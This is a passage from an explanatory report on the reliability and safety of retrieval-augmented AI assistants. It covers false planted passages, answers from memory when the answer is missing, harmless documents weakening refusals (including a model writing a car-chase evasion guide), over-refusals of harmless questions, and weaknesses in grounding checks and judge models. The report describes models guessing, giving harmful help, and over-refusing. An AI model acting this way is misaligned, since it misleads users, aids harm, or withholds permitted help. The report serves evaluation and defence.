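- The recursive system gathers every passage from the articles that a wider search found, typically about 2,600, and has the model write short programs to sort and compare them.

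| System | Correct without the false passage | Gave the false answer, all questions | Gave the false answer, when it received the passage and was otherwise correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 32.8% | 49.3% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 18.7% | 16.1% |

The last column gives the cleanest comparison because it leaves out questions that a system got wrong even without the false passage and those for which the passage never reached it. In the plain system, one false passage among ten changed about half of the correct answers to the false one. The agent and the recursive system gave the false answer much less often, about 15% of the time.

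For users, the column covering all questions matters more. The false passage reached the plain system's top ten for about 61.5% of questions, which kept its overall rate of false answers down to a third. It reached the recursive system for about 94.5%, because that system reads many more passages. The recursive system therefore gave the false answer more often overall than the agent did, although the two gave it about equally often once they had read the false passage. Reading more passages makes a system less likely to miss one it needs, as in the hospital example, but also exposes it to more false ones.

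Korn can't tell how much of the recursive system's resistance to the false passage came from comparing passages and how much came from the number of true passages around it. The debate system is also hard to assess, because it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without a false passage, and Korn's version differed from the original design in ways that may have weakened it.

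When Korn instead used documents written to deceive, the documents misled the plain system on 81.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and the recursive system on 24.4%.

The plain false passage seems to have harmed answers more than the outdated passages did in the Wikipedia test, where the largest model gave harmful answers to about 14% of questions. The models and prompts differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. One likely reason is that the Wikipedia prompts gave dates and a rule for choosing between passages, while a false passage may contain nothing to show that it should be ignored.

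An ordinary mistake in a hospital's index could do less harm than these figures imply, or more. Each of Korn's false passages directly addressed a test question, while a typing error in a long guideline affects only the few questions that touch on it. But the correct facts were in Wikipedia, where other passages often repeat them, and the model may have learned them from there in training. If a hospital's only page on a drug contains the wrong dose, searching again will not find the right one. A reviewer who reads a random sample of documents is also unlikely to see that page.

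### Missing documents and the model's memory

Removing a document should make the system abstain on questions that only this document could answer, but the model may instead answer from what it learned in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured how often this happens in commercial products, using "knowledge-gap canaries", which are questions whose answers are absent from the index.

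All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products they tested. They disclose this and have released their logs so that others can recompute the results. They had models from three companies grade the answers, which were not labeled by product. CustomGPT.ai's product did not come first on their main measure.

The experiment used 1,000 short factual questions and one web document for each. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. These questions were kept in the test, and each product was asked every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product without an answer in the index.

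| Product and model | Answered when the answer was absent | Of these, correct | Abstained, all questions | Correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini search, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 | 33 | 0.2% | 96.8% |
| OpenAI search, GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 | 6 | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 | 6 | 11.1% | 86.6% |

The Gemini product had the highest overall accuracy and almost never abstained. The other two differed on absent answers by one question out of 18, which is too small a difference to mean anything. Across the three products, 29 of the 74 answers to these questions (39%) were wrong, compared with 2% to 3% of the answers each product gave over the whole test.

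Do Rosario and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy rewards such guessing, and they use a score that penalises it. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4. If a system has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − 4(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.8. Under the scoring in the Wikipedia test, where a wrong answer costs 1 point, it pays to answer whenever p exceeds 0.5. Under plain accuracy a guess never costs anything. They also count every answer to an absent-answer question as wrong, even if it is true, because the documents could not have supported it.

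A cautious system may also decline questions it could answer. The CustomGPT.ai product abstained 289 times on questions whose answers were in its index, or about one time in ten. In 89% of those cases, its search had returned no sources. The OpenAI product's abstention rate implies that it declined only about 2% of answerable questions, yet it answered almost as few of the questions whose answers were missing. A system can therefore decline most unsupported questions without refusing many that it can answer.

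The OpenAI and Gemini products received a message telling them to use the documents and to decline otherwise. The CustomGPT.ai product did not, because its platform doesn't accept such a message with each question. If this had any effect, it should have put the authors' own product at a disadvantage. The other two received identical wording and still answered 22% and 98% of the absent-answer trials, so the instruction alone cannot explain the difference between them. The cause could be the models, the search, or how each company set up its product.

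The Gemini result looks quite different from that of the Wikipedia test, where Ouyang and colleagues found that models' answers tended to express uncertainty when the search returned neither the current nor the outdated answer. One explanation is that the canary questions were about settled public facts, which a model could well have learned in training. The Wikipedia questions were about facts that had changed in the second half of 2024, too recently for models of that year to have learned the new answers reliably. The documents may also have helped, since a page collected for a canary question could include details about its subject that narrowed down the answer without stating it.

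A result from Sun and colleagues supports the explanation from memory. They asked 20 questions that their fictional company's documents didn't answer, designed so that a search would return plausible but insufficient pages. GPT-5.4 recognised that the answer was missing every time, with all three search methods. Because the company was fictional, the model had no facts about it to remember.

Do Rosario and colleagues predict that a product which never declines to answer would invent answers about private documents, because its model has nothing correct to recall. They did not test private documents, and the closest check is the test with the fictional company. Its results do not support the prediction for GPT-5.4, which was already fairly cautious in the canary study. Neither study tested the Gemini product, which prompted the prediction, on an organisation it could not have known, so the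 prediction remains open for that product.

Hospitals hold some information that a model cannot have learned in training, such as a ward's internal telephone list, and some that it may have learned word for word, such as a national guideline. Suppose a hospital withdraws its copy of that guideline because the recommended dose has changed. The deletion does not change what the model learned in training, so the assistant could continue to recommend the old dose, now without a source. An unchanged answer after a deletion can therefore indicate a problem, but a test for excess answer churn would miss it because that test looks for answers that changed.

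The effect of a model's memory is hard to predict from one system to another. With the stale index in *LENS*, the model seems to have relied less on its memory, whereas the Gemini product in the canary study answered regardless. An operator can check this by saving the questions that a document answers and asking them again after deleting it. The system should abstain unless another document supports an answer.

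### How often these conditions arise

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how often the problem would occur. Korn planted a false passage for every question, and Sulpovar and colleagues asked only about facts on which two versions disagreed. The results therefore show how often a system fails when the problem is present. To estimate the harm in use, an operator must multiply the added failure rate by the share of real questions in which the problem occurs.

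The share of questions that bring up both versions of a document can matter more than the difference between two models. In the Wikipedia test, an outdated passage raised the largest model's rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points. With that increase, there would be about one extra harmful answer per thousand questions if 1% of questions bring up both versions, and about thirty if 30% do.

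The gaps in the canary study arose by accident, in 1.8% of cases. But the study's collection was built around the test questions, with one document chosen to answer each. Real users also ask about subjects that no document covers, so gaps could be much more common in practice.

An operator can measure some of these shares from a system's logs. If passages carry version labels, software can count the prompts that contain two versions of the same document. It can also count the questions for which the search found nothing closely related, although a related page may still lack the answer. False documents are harder to count, because an unnoticed error looks like any other passage in the log.

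## Experiments on unsafe answers from harmless documents

Retrieval can lead to bad answers even when nothing is wrong with the documents. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. In several experiments, some models refused these requests less often when the prompt contained retrieved passages, even harmless ones. An operator therefore can't conclude that an update is safe just because they screened every new document and found no problem.

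A refusal of this kind is different from an abstention for lack of information, but many safety tests count both as safe.

### Eleven models with and without documents

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. The questions covered sixteen kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. For retrieval, a keyword search returned five Wikipedia paragraphs per question, and the researchers instructed the model to use only those. An automated judge, Meta's Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

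Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. With retrieval, its unsafe answers covered all sixteen categories, up from seven. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly. Allowing a model to use its own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

The documents explain only a small part of this. Two models screened the paragraphs, and the researchers corrected false alarms by hand. 5.3% of the sets of five included a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

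| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents did more harm when they appeared, but they were rare. Perfect screening would have lowered Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, assuming the search returned safe paragraphs in place of the unsafe ones. Safe documents do not make every model less safe, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed with them. Gemma-7B looks slightly safer with them, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. An and colleagues conclude that it was bad at using documents.

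A single paragraph in the prompt was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs made unsafe answers more likely. This does not show that a larger index is more dangerous, because adding documents to an index does not change the number of passages in the prompt (k).

One request was for a guide to evading the police in a car chase. The search returned paragraphs on subjects such as the history of car chases and the fighter aircraft of the Second World War. Llama-3-8B refused the request without these paragraphs but wrote the guide when given them, although most of its advice came from elsewhere. It took only one point from them, about the GPS trackers that police use to follow cars, and recommended these trackers to the fleeing driver.

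An and colleagues suggest two explanations, both conjectures. Relevant documents may lead a model to treat a topic as acceptable. Safety training on plain questions may also fail to carry over to summarising sources. Every prompt with documents also told the model to use them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the task.

### Later tests

An and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are now old. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, with and without search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without search, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the search software. GPT-4o-mini's drop with Wikipedia is within the margin of error, but Gemma 3's refusal rate fell from 88% to 63%. A safety reminder in the prompt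 usually recovered only part of the loss.

Yu and colleagues also varied the search for one model, Llama 3.2. One document accounted for most of the change, and further documents added little. An and colleagues, in contrast, found that the risk kept growing as documents were added. Better search results did not make Llama 3.2 less safe.

These studies did not control exactly what the documents contained, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) supplied the documents directly in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They tested five open models under four conditions, using 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could at least partly answer. The table shows how often a response contained the harmful information requested.

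| Model (size in billions of parameters) | No documents | Unrelated documents | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Document with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12) | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 (8) | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 (14) | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

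Three automated judges also rated the responses for harm, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. Documents on the topic made Qwen clearly less safe than it was without documents, and Phi-4 slightly less safe. The other three models gave unsafe responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. One Qwen response said that the documents lacked the requested information, then gave harmful instructions anyway.

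The effect An and colleagues reported therefore appeared clearly in only one of these five models. The change of models may not be the main reason for the difference in results, since Llama 3.1 is closely related to Llama 3. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a stricter standard for harmless documents, rejecting any set that contained even a partial answer. They also excluded requests to write harmful material and requests for specialised advice, such as legal advice. A model can often meet such requests without any particular fact, as with the car-chase guide, so harmless passages may matter more for these requests.

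The documents that contained answers were ordinary Wikipedia articles, and a person screening them for an index might well accept them. A hospital's page on treating overdoses is harmless to emergency staff, but it could inform somebody who intends self-harm. Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful answers to questions about suicide and self-harm when a document contained the answer. Whether a document is harmless can depend on who asks a question and what they ask, and a screener who reads only the document doesn't know either.

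None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because asking their test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The effect persists in some fairly recent small models, but its size in the strongest current models is unknown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result gives some reason to expect that a well-trained model can largely avoid it.

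### How much depends on the judge

An and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 with another automated judge, and the two agreed on 85% of answers. The 15% on which they disagreed exceeds Llama-3-8B's total rate of unsafe answers, so the exact rates are not very reliable. A rise from 0.3% to 9.2% under the same judge is stronger evidence, unless that judge wrongly flags safe answers more often when they are based on documents.

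Indira Saravanan and Fraser found only moderate agreement between some pairs of judges. These pairs scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions about financial crime, one judge flagged 0.8% of responses and another flagged 23%. But the differences between the four conditions looked broadly similar whichever judge they used, so the direction of an effect seems more reliable than its size.

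Retrieved text can also affect the model that judges whether an answer is safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as safety classifiers. Each rated the same answers twice, once with the original question and once with five retrieved passages added to it. On average, the added passages reversed 8.4% of the verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of these reversals by hand, and 64% had gone from right to wrong. When the classifiers rated only the questions, all of which were harmful, 10.9% of verdicts changed, and most of those changes were also from right to wrong.

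An update could therefore change the verdict on an answer even if the answer itself stayed the same. A before-and-after safety test can avoid this by showing the judge only the question and the answer, as An and colleagues did. A grounding check can't do this because it needs the passages.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired such questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions, while Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Most of the prompts deliberately included harmful passages, so these rates don't represent a typical index, but they show how much models can differ.

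In a hospital, for example, adding a guide to spotting forged prescriptions could make the assistant refuse a pharmacist's ordinary question about prescriptions. A test made up only of harmful requests would miss this problem and could even score the update as an improvement.

### What this implies for updates

These studies mainly compare retrieval with no retrieval. An operator who updates an index already uses retrieval, so any general loss of refusals may have happened when the model first received documents. None of the studies compared an index with its updated version, so the claim that an update made up of harmless documents can weaken refusals further is an inference from their results.

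The strongest support for the inference comes from comparing unrelated documents with documents on the topic in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Both conditions involve retrieval, and switching from the first to the second resembles an update that adds the first documents on a subject. All five models gave more harmful information with documents on the topic, and Ministral's rate rose from 0.9% to 18.8%. With unrelated documents, the models often declined because they lacked information, not because the request was harmful. An assistant can therefore look safe only because its index has nothing on a dangerous subject, and an update can remove that protection. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of such an update, however, because a real search of the old index would return the closest passages it had, not random ones.

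An and colleagues also optimised attack prompts to make a model answer harmful questions when given a fixed set of five documents. The prompts succeeded less often when the search returned different documents, so security tests may also need repeating after an update.

The closest experiment to a test of successive snapshots used a different kind of store, made up of notes that agents save on past tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that retrieve three of these notes at each step. The notes came only from harmless tasks, and the underlying models did not change. On a test of harmful tasks in a web browser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of the tasks without notes and 23% with them. GPT-4o went from 37% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 48% to 61%. The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests.

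Longer prompts do not seem to explain the rise. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates in the browser test stayed within three points of their original values. They attribute the rise to the notes' content, which describes how to complete tasks but seldom when to decline them. Notes that recorded refusals made the agents safer but less successful at harmless tasks.

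Zhao and colleagues also tested some agents after every 20 steps as the notes accumulated. The rates rose mostly in the early steps, then levelled off above their starting point. If document indexes behave the same way, the first additions will matter more than later routine ones. But these agents started with no notes, so much of the rise again reflects the change from no retrieval to retrieval. Notes on how to do something also differ from a page of facts, although a hospital's procedure manual might be more like them.

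A direct experiment would put the same questions to the same model before and after a realistic update, with k and the instructions unchanged. All the documents in both snapshots would have to pass screening. The questions should include harmful requests the assistant might receive and harmless ones on the same subjects. The model should answer every question at least twice with each snapshot, as in Ning and Li's test. A control update with the same number of documents on an unrelated subject would help show whether the subject matters. The judge should not be told which snapshot the model used, and people should check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

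The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose an update turns 3% of answers from safe to unsafe and 2% from unsafe to safe. With one answer per question from each snapshot, researchers would need about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The question set that An and colleagues used is large enough, but the *RAG-Safety-Bench* experiment had only 346 questions.

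No published experiment appears to have tested how changing a document index affects a model's answers to harmful questions. Ning and Li enlarged an index but did not ask harmful questions, and An and colleagues left collections that change, such as news archives, to future work. Researchers could run this test mostly with existing materials, by putting An and colleagues' questions to a model that uses Ning and Li's seven-part index.

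## How grounding checks work and how often they err

After an update, an assistant can give far more answers than its operator has time to read. The usual automated safeguard is a grounding check, in which software compares each answer with the passages the model received and flags claims they don't support. Many checks summarise the result as a support score, the share of an answer's claims that the passages support.

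### From an answer to a score

Suppose that after the update, a doctor asks the hospital assistant about tarvexin for pneumonia. The search returns the new guideline, the old dosing page and the ward protocol. This time the model writes: "Adults should take tarvexin 500 mg twice daily for five days. They can change from drip to tablets after 48 hours. Tarvexin is safe to take with blood thinners."

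A language model first splits the answer into claims. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) gives a typical set of rules for this step. Each claim must make one specific assertion and make sense by itself, so the model replaces "they" with, for example, "adults with pneumonia". The model leaves out introductions and other text that asserts nothing.

The software then pairs each claim with either everything the search returned or, like the commercial tool in *Deepchecks* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2026), only the parts most relevant to that claim. Finally, a judge, often another language model, classifies the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by those passages.

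| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with pneumonia take tarvexin 500 mg twice daily | New guideline, dosing page | Supported |
| The course lasts five days | New guideline | Supported |
| Adults with pneumonia can change from drip to tablets after 48 hours | Ward protocol | Supported |
| Tarvexin is safe to take with blood thinners | None | Unmentioned |

The support score is

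supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

RAGAS, a common evaluation library, calculates its "faithfulness" score in this way, according to *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026).

A score of 0.75 doesn't show which claim failed. The score would be the same if the last sentence were "Take the tablets with food", although that mistake would matter much less. It would also be the same if the unsupported claim were the correct kidney exception, which the model had learned in training.

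A longer answer can also score higher despite containing the same unsupported claim. With four more supported claims, this answer would score 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, and still include the claim about blood thinners. An operator should therefore keep the verdict on every claim and review the unsupported ones, especially in answers about doses and other risky subjects.

It also helps to know whether the documents contradict a claim or don't mention it, because a single score combines the two. A contradiction suggests that the model misread a passage or followed a different one. If the documents don't mention the claim, the model probably drew it from memory or invented it.

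Verdicts vary from run to run. In the wiki comparison, repeating the scoring changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts and moved overall rates by up to four percentage points. If the average score falls by two points after an update, an operator should therefore score the same answers again before attributing the drop to the documents.

The same study redid its first round of scoring because the software had cut passages short before the judge received them. This affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from one system and none of the 241 from the other, so the comparison was unfair. An update that makes passages longer could cause a similar problem if the check limits their length.

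### Support is different from a lack of contradiction

Two tools can measure different things under the name "faithfulness". *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions and also tested the model without any passages. The answers written without passages scored 0.978 for faithfulness, higher than the 0.893 to 0.902 for answers written with them.

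Bal and Puhan explain that their tool, DeepEval, gives a high score when no claim contradicts the passages. If there are no passages, there is nothing to contradict. In simplified form, the tool calculates

(all claims − contradicted claims) ÷ all claims.

The tarvexin answer scores 1 on this measure because no passage mentions blood thinners. If the search had returned no passages, the answer would still score 1, but its support score would fall from 0.75 to 0.

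A measure's name doesn't reliably show whether it counts supported claims or contradictions. Bal and Puhan define faithfulness as support for every claim, but their explanation of the result depends on contradictions. An easy test is to run the check once with the passages removed. If the score stays high, the check counts contradictions.

This matters most when an update removes a document. The search may then return passages about something else, which an answer from the model's memory won't contradict, so the score could rise even though the answer has lost its source. In the biomedical study, a separate measure of whether the answer addressed the question did reveal the problem. It was 0.287 without passages and at least 0.658 with them.

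Support scores can penalise abstentions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), RAGAS scored 20 answers to questions that the supplied information covered only in part. Every answer scored below 1, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counts anything the passages don't state as unsupported, including arithmetic on figures from the passages and the sentence "I don't have that information".

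An update that adds no new information but makes an assistant say more often that the documents lack an answer could lower its support score. To avoid this, an operator can score these abstentions separately by checking whether the documents really lacked the answer.

### Four methods of checking

Scoring text claim by claim became common after 2023. FActScore, published that year, measured how many of the facts in a long text were accurate, and RAGAS applied a similar method to answers and retrieved passages. In 2024, RAGTruth collected model-written text in which people had marked the unsupported parts. LLM-AggreFact, from the same year, combined RAGTruth with ten other labelled datasets and became the main public test of grounding checks.

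**Trained entailment classifiers.** A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. Developers can train a small model to recognise entailment using many pairs of passages and claims. Such a model costs little to run, and operators can run it on their own computers. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that scored 78.1% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, against 75.9% for the much larger GPT-4o. The small model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a version without this step scored 57.5%.

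These classifiers can look better in tests than they are in use. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained classifier had an F1 score of 99.6% on errors from a model told to make things up, but 66% to 69% on errors that models made without such instructions. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. Deliberate errors seem to have features that make them easy to spot.

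Some grounding checks use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The model receives the claim, the passages and instructions for judging them. This method needs no training data, and the model can output an explanation with its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that a simple judge of this kind did about as well as more elaborate detectors.

Several companies now sell "decision models", which return a probability instead of written text. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) independently tested one on unsupported claims and nine other kinds of failure. Its probabilities ranked cases well from least to most suspicious, but were often too high or too low overall. Guo and colleagues recommend using about ten labelled examples to choose the probability above which to flag a case.

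**Exact matching** uses software to search the passages for each name and number in an answer. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a version for business documents in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. It tolerates small differences in format and looks for a nearby label, such as "Total:". It does not use a language model, so fluent wording does not make an invented name or number harder to catch. The researchers' company, FlowX.AI, sells the system, and the performance figures in their example are illustrative, not measured.

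Matching works badly when the assistant draws a conclusion from the passages. If the kidney page were in the prompt, the assistant could correctly turn "halve each dose" into 250 mg, but matching would flag that number because it appears in no passage. Matching can also miss errors, since "500 mg" would pass even if the assistant recommended it for a child.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checking system that includes a rule for comparing numbers. In their test, the rule wrongly rejected 107 supported claims, about 0.5% of all the supported claims, and caught 29 unsupported ones, about 0.4% of all the unsupported claims. The rule therefore probably did about as much harm as good.

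If an answer cites its sources, software can run a citation check, which compares each claim with only the passage it cites. Suppose the assistant cites the old dosing page for the five-day course. A check against all the passages would pass the claim because the new guideline supports it. A citation check would fail it because the dosing page contains nothing about five days, so a doctor who opened that page couldn't confirm the claim. In the wiki comparison, any claim without a citation counted as unsupported.

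### How often the best checks are wrong

The LLM-AggreFact test contains 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and a human label. Its main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of sensitivity (the share of unsupported claims that a check flags) and specificity (the share of supported claims that it passes). Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.5%, matching the best result on the public leaderboard in November 2026. It asks up to three models about each claim and combines their answers with fixed rules. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it. They finalized the system before running the test and published its verdict on every claim, so others can confirm the score. But they have not released the code or named the models, so nobody else can repeat the test.

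On average, the system flagged 77.2% of unsupported claims and passed 81.9% of supported ones. One of its three models, used alone, passed 89.1% of supported claims but flagged only 66.6% of unsupported ones.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of text. The table shows the results for five of the eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Unsupported claims flagged (sensitivity) | Supported claims passed (specificity) |
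|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth: text written from supplied passages | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| LFQA: long answers to questions | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| WiCE: Wikipedia sentences and their sources | 92.7% | 71.2% |
| AggreFact-CNN: summaries of news articles | 57.9% | 95.0% |
| ExpertQA: answers to experts' questions | 59.5% | 60.5% |

RAGTruth is the closest of these to a document assistant. The system flagged about 1,150 unsupported claims and 2,280 supported ones, so two out of three flags were wrong, even though the figures for RAGTruth look good. This happened because 92% of its claims are supported, so even a modest error rate on them produces many false alarms. A pass was much more reliable than a flag, since fewer than 1% of the claims that the system passed were unsupported.

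The false alarms add up when an answer contains several claims. If the system passes each supported claim 84.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass all four claims in a fully supported answer only 52% of the time (0.849⁴). The errors probably aren't independent, so the true figure may be higher. Still, staff who must review every flagged answer could soon start to ignore the flags. An operator who uses the flagged share to estimate the real error rate also has to correct for the check's mistakes.

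Overall agreement with human labels can be misleading because most claims are supported. A check that approved everything in RAGTruth would agree with the labels 92% of the time and miss every unsupported claim. Hobbs and Hinson's system agreed with the labels only about 85% of the time, but it caught nine out of ten unsupported claims.

In *ragR* (2026), a RAGAS-style score agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of items. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), RAGAS gave 50 answers an average of 0.764, close to the 0.745 and 0.701 from two human experts. These results suggest the scores are about right on average, but they don't show what share of unsupported claims the checks caught.

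*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared human and automated ratings of faithfulness for 100 responses from a working system. People gave an average of 4.78 out of 5, and the automated judge gave 4.82. Nearly every answer was good, so the averages could hardly differ, which makes them a weak test of the judge. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only moderate, at 0.59.

Some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed cases where language models disagreed with the original labels of two collections of summaries. The reviewers agreed with each other only 83% to 87% of the time. A perfect check would therefore score below 100% on such labels, though nobody knows how far below on LLM-AggreFact.

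### Why results may be worse on an operator's own documents

Long documents seem to be harder to check. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a balanced accuracy of 81.0% on documents under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more. One of its models fell from 80.2% to 74.7%. The short and long documents came from different datasets, so length may not be the only cause. An update that replaces short passages with long ones could still make the check less accurate, even if the answers stay the same.

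Grounding checks can also do better on public data than in practice. Gerner and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that sells Deepchecks, compared Deepchecks with RAGAS and with LangSmith, a rival commercial tool. Each test used 100 answers, half of them good.

| Test data | Deepchecks | LangSmith | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three public datasets | 94% to 96% | 84% to 96% | 59% to 78% |
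| Client's technical support answers | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Client's answers about job candidates | 81% | 54% | 46% |

The ranking deserves little weight because the tests come from a company that sells one of the ranked products. Gerner and colleagues also had to combine several RAGAS and LangSmith scores into a single verdict, which those tools don't normally give. The fall in performance from public to client data is more convincing because it affected the seller's own product too. The researchers made the bad answers in the public datasets by altering good ones, so the fall may be another case of deliberate errors being easier to find.

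Using several judges helps a little. Hobbs and Hinson's system beat two of its three models by about two points, but had no clear advantage over the third. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained software to predict which of ten models would judge a given text reliably. Their results improved as the panel grew to about five to eight judges, then slipped slightly. The gain may not justify running several judges on every answer, though it might for the riskiest ones.

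Most operators would learn more from testing a checker on a few hundred claims from their own documents than from any leaderboard. People would have to label the claims, and the sample would need enough unsupported ones to measure sensitivity. The sensitivity of 57.9% on AggreFact-CNN was measured on only 57 unsupported claims, so the system's balanced accuracy on that dataset has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

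### When the same model writes and checks the answers

Using one model both to write answers and to check them is convenient, but the model might overlook its own mistakes. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Eval-Pair Matrix* with GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

They changed one fact in the passages for each question and had all three models answer from the changed version. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Each model then checked all the answers against the original passages, without being told about the change. An answer that gave 35% was therefore a known error.

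The main analysis covered 275 questions. The judges caught between 78% and 91% of the known errors, depending on which model wrote the answer and which one judged it. To test whether models miss more errors when judging their own answers, Selvam and Ghosh compared different judges' verdicts on the same answer. The share of errors that judges caught in their own answers was 0.5 percentage points lower than the share the other two judges caught, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher. These results show no sign that models generally overlook their own errors.

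The average combines opposite results. Gemini caught 6.0 points more of the errors in its own answers than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught almost four points fewer of the errors in theirs. This is probably because Gemini was the most sensitive judge of all the models' answers. In this test, the choice of judge mattered more than whether the judge had written the answer.

A match had one clear effect. When an answer avoided the planted error, the model that wrote it was 4.3 points less likely than the other judges to flag it. Selvam and Ghosh do not consider this a sign of leniency. They reviewed 25 flags on such answers and found that 22 pointed to some other real error and none was definitely a false alarm.

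This is only partly reassuring. If most of those flags were right, a judge that raised fewer may have missed real errors in its own model's answers. The reviewers also checked 31 unflagged answers and found no missed errors, but that sample is too small to rule out a difference of four points.

The test included one model from each company, so it can't show whether two models from the same family miss the same errors. The planted errors all contradicted the source, and a judge may treat claims the source doesn't mention differently.

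*When the Knowledge Runs Out* gives weak evidence that judge models are lenient towards answers from their own model family. The author replaced a judge from Anthropic's Claude Haiku line with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and judged the same answers again. The measured rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's answers, and from 0.26 to 0.41 for answers from a Llama model. The larger rise for Haiku's answers could mean that the Haiku judge had been lenient towards them, but the two models also write differently, and the author says the data can't show which explanation is right.

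Changing the judge and changing the index each affect the score enough that an operator who does both at once can't tell which one moved it. The same judge, either old or new, should score the answers from both snapshots.

### Questions to ask after an update

A support score measures only one of the things an operator needs to know about an updated system. Commey recommends testing the search and the answers separately, and including questions whose answers aren't in the documents. The table lists five questions and a more direct way to answer each.

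| Question | Does a support score answer it? | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search return the right passages? | No | List the passages that each test question needs, and look for them in the results |
| Do the passages support the answer? | Yes, with the error rates above | Have a person read the claims that the check flags |
| Are the passages current and authoritative? | No | Compare their version and status with a register of documents in force |
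| Does each citation support its sentence? | Only if the check compares each claim with the passage it cites | Check each citation separately |
| Should the system have abstained? | Not reliably | Ask some questions that the documents can answer and some that they can't |

The hospital's original error shows why the questions need separate tests. The answer left out the kidney exception, but it would pass the tests of support, currency and citation, and the assistant had no obvious reason to abstain. A tester would find the error only by checking the search, and only if they had listed the kidney page among the passages the answer needed.

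*AI Assurance* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, in which the search misses an important document but the model faithfully uses everything it receives. Listing the needed passages takes work, and someone has to revise the list when the documents change. Commey suggests starting with a target of about 80% of the needed documents in the top five results and adjusting it for the risk; 80% would be far too low for drug doses.

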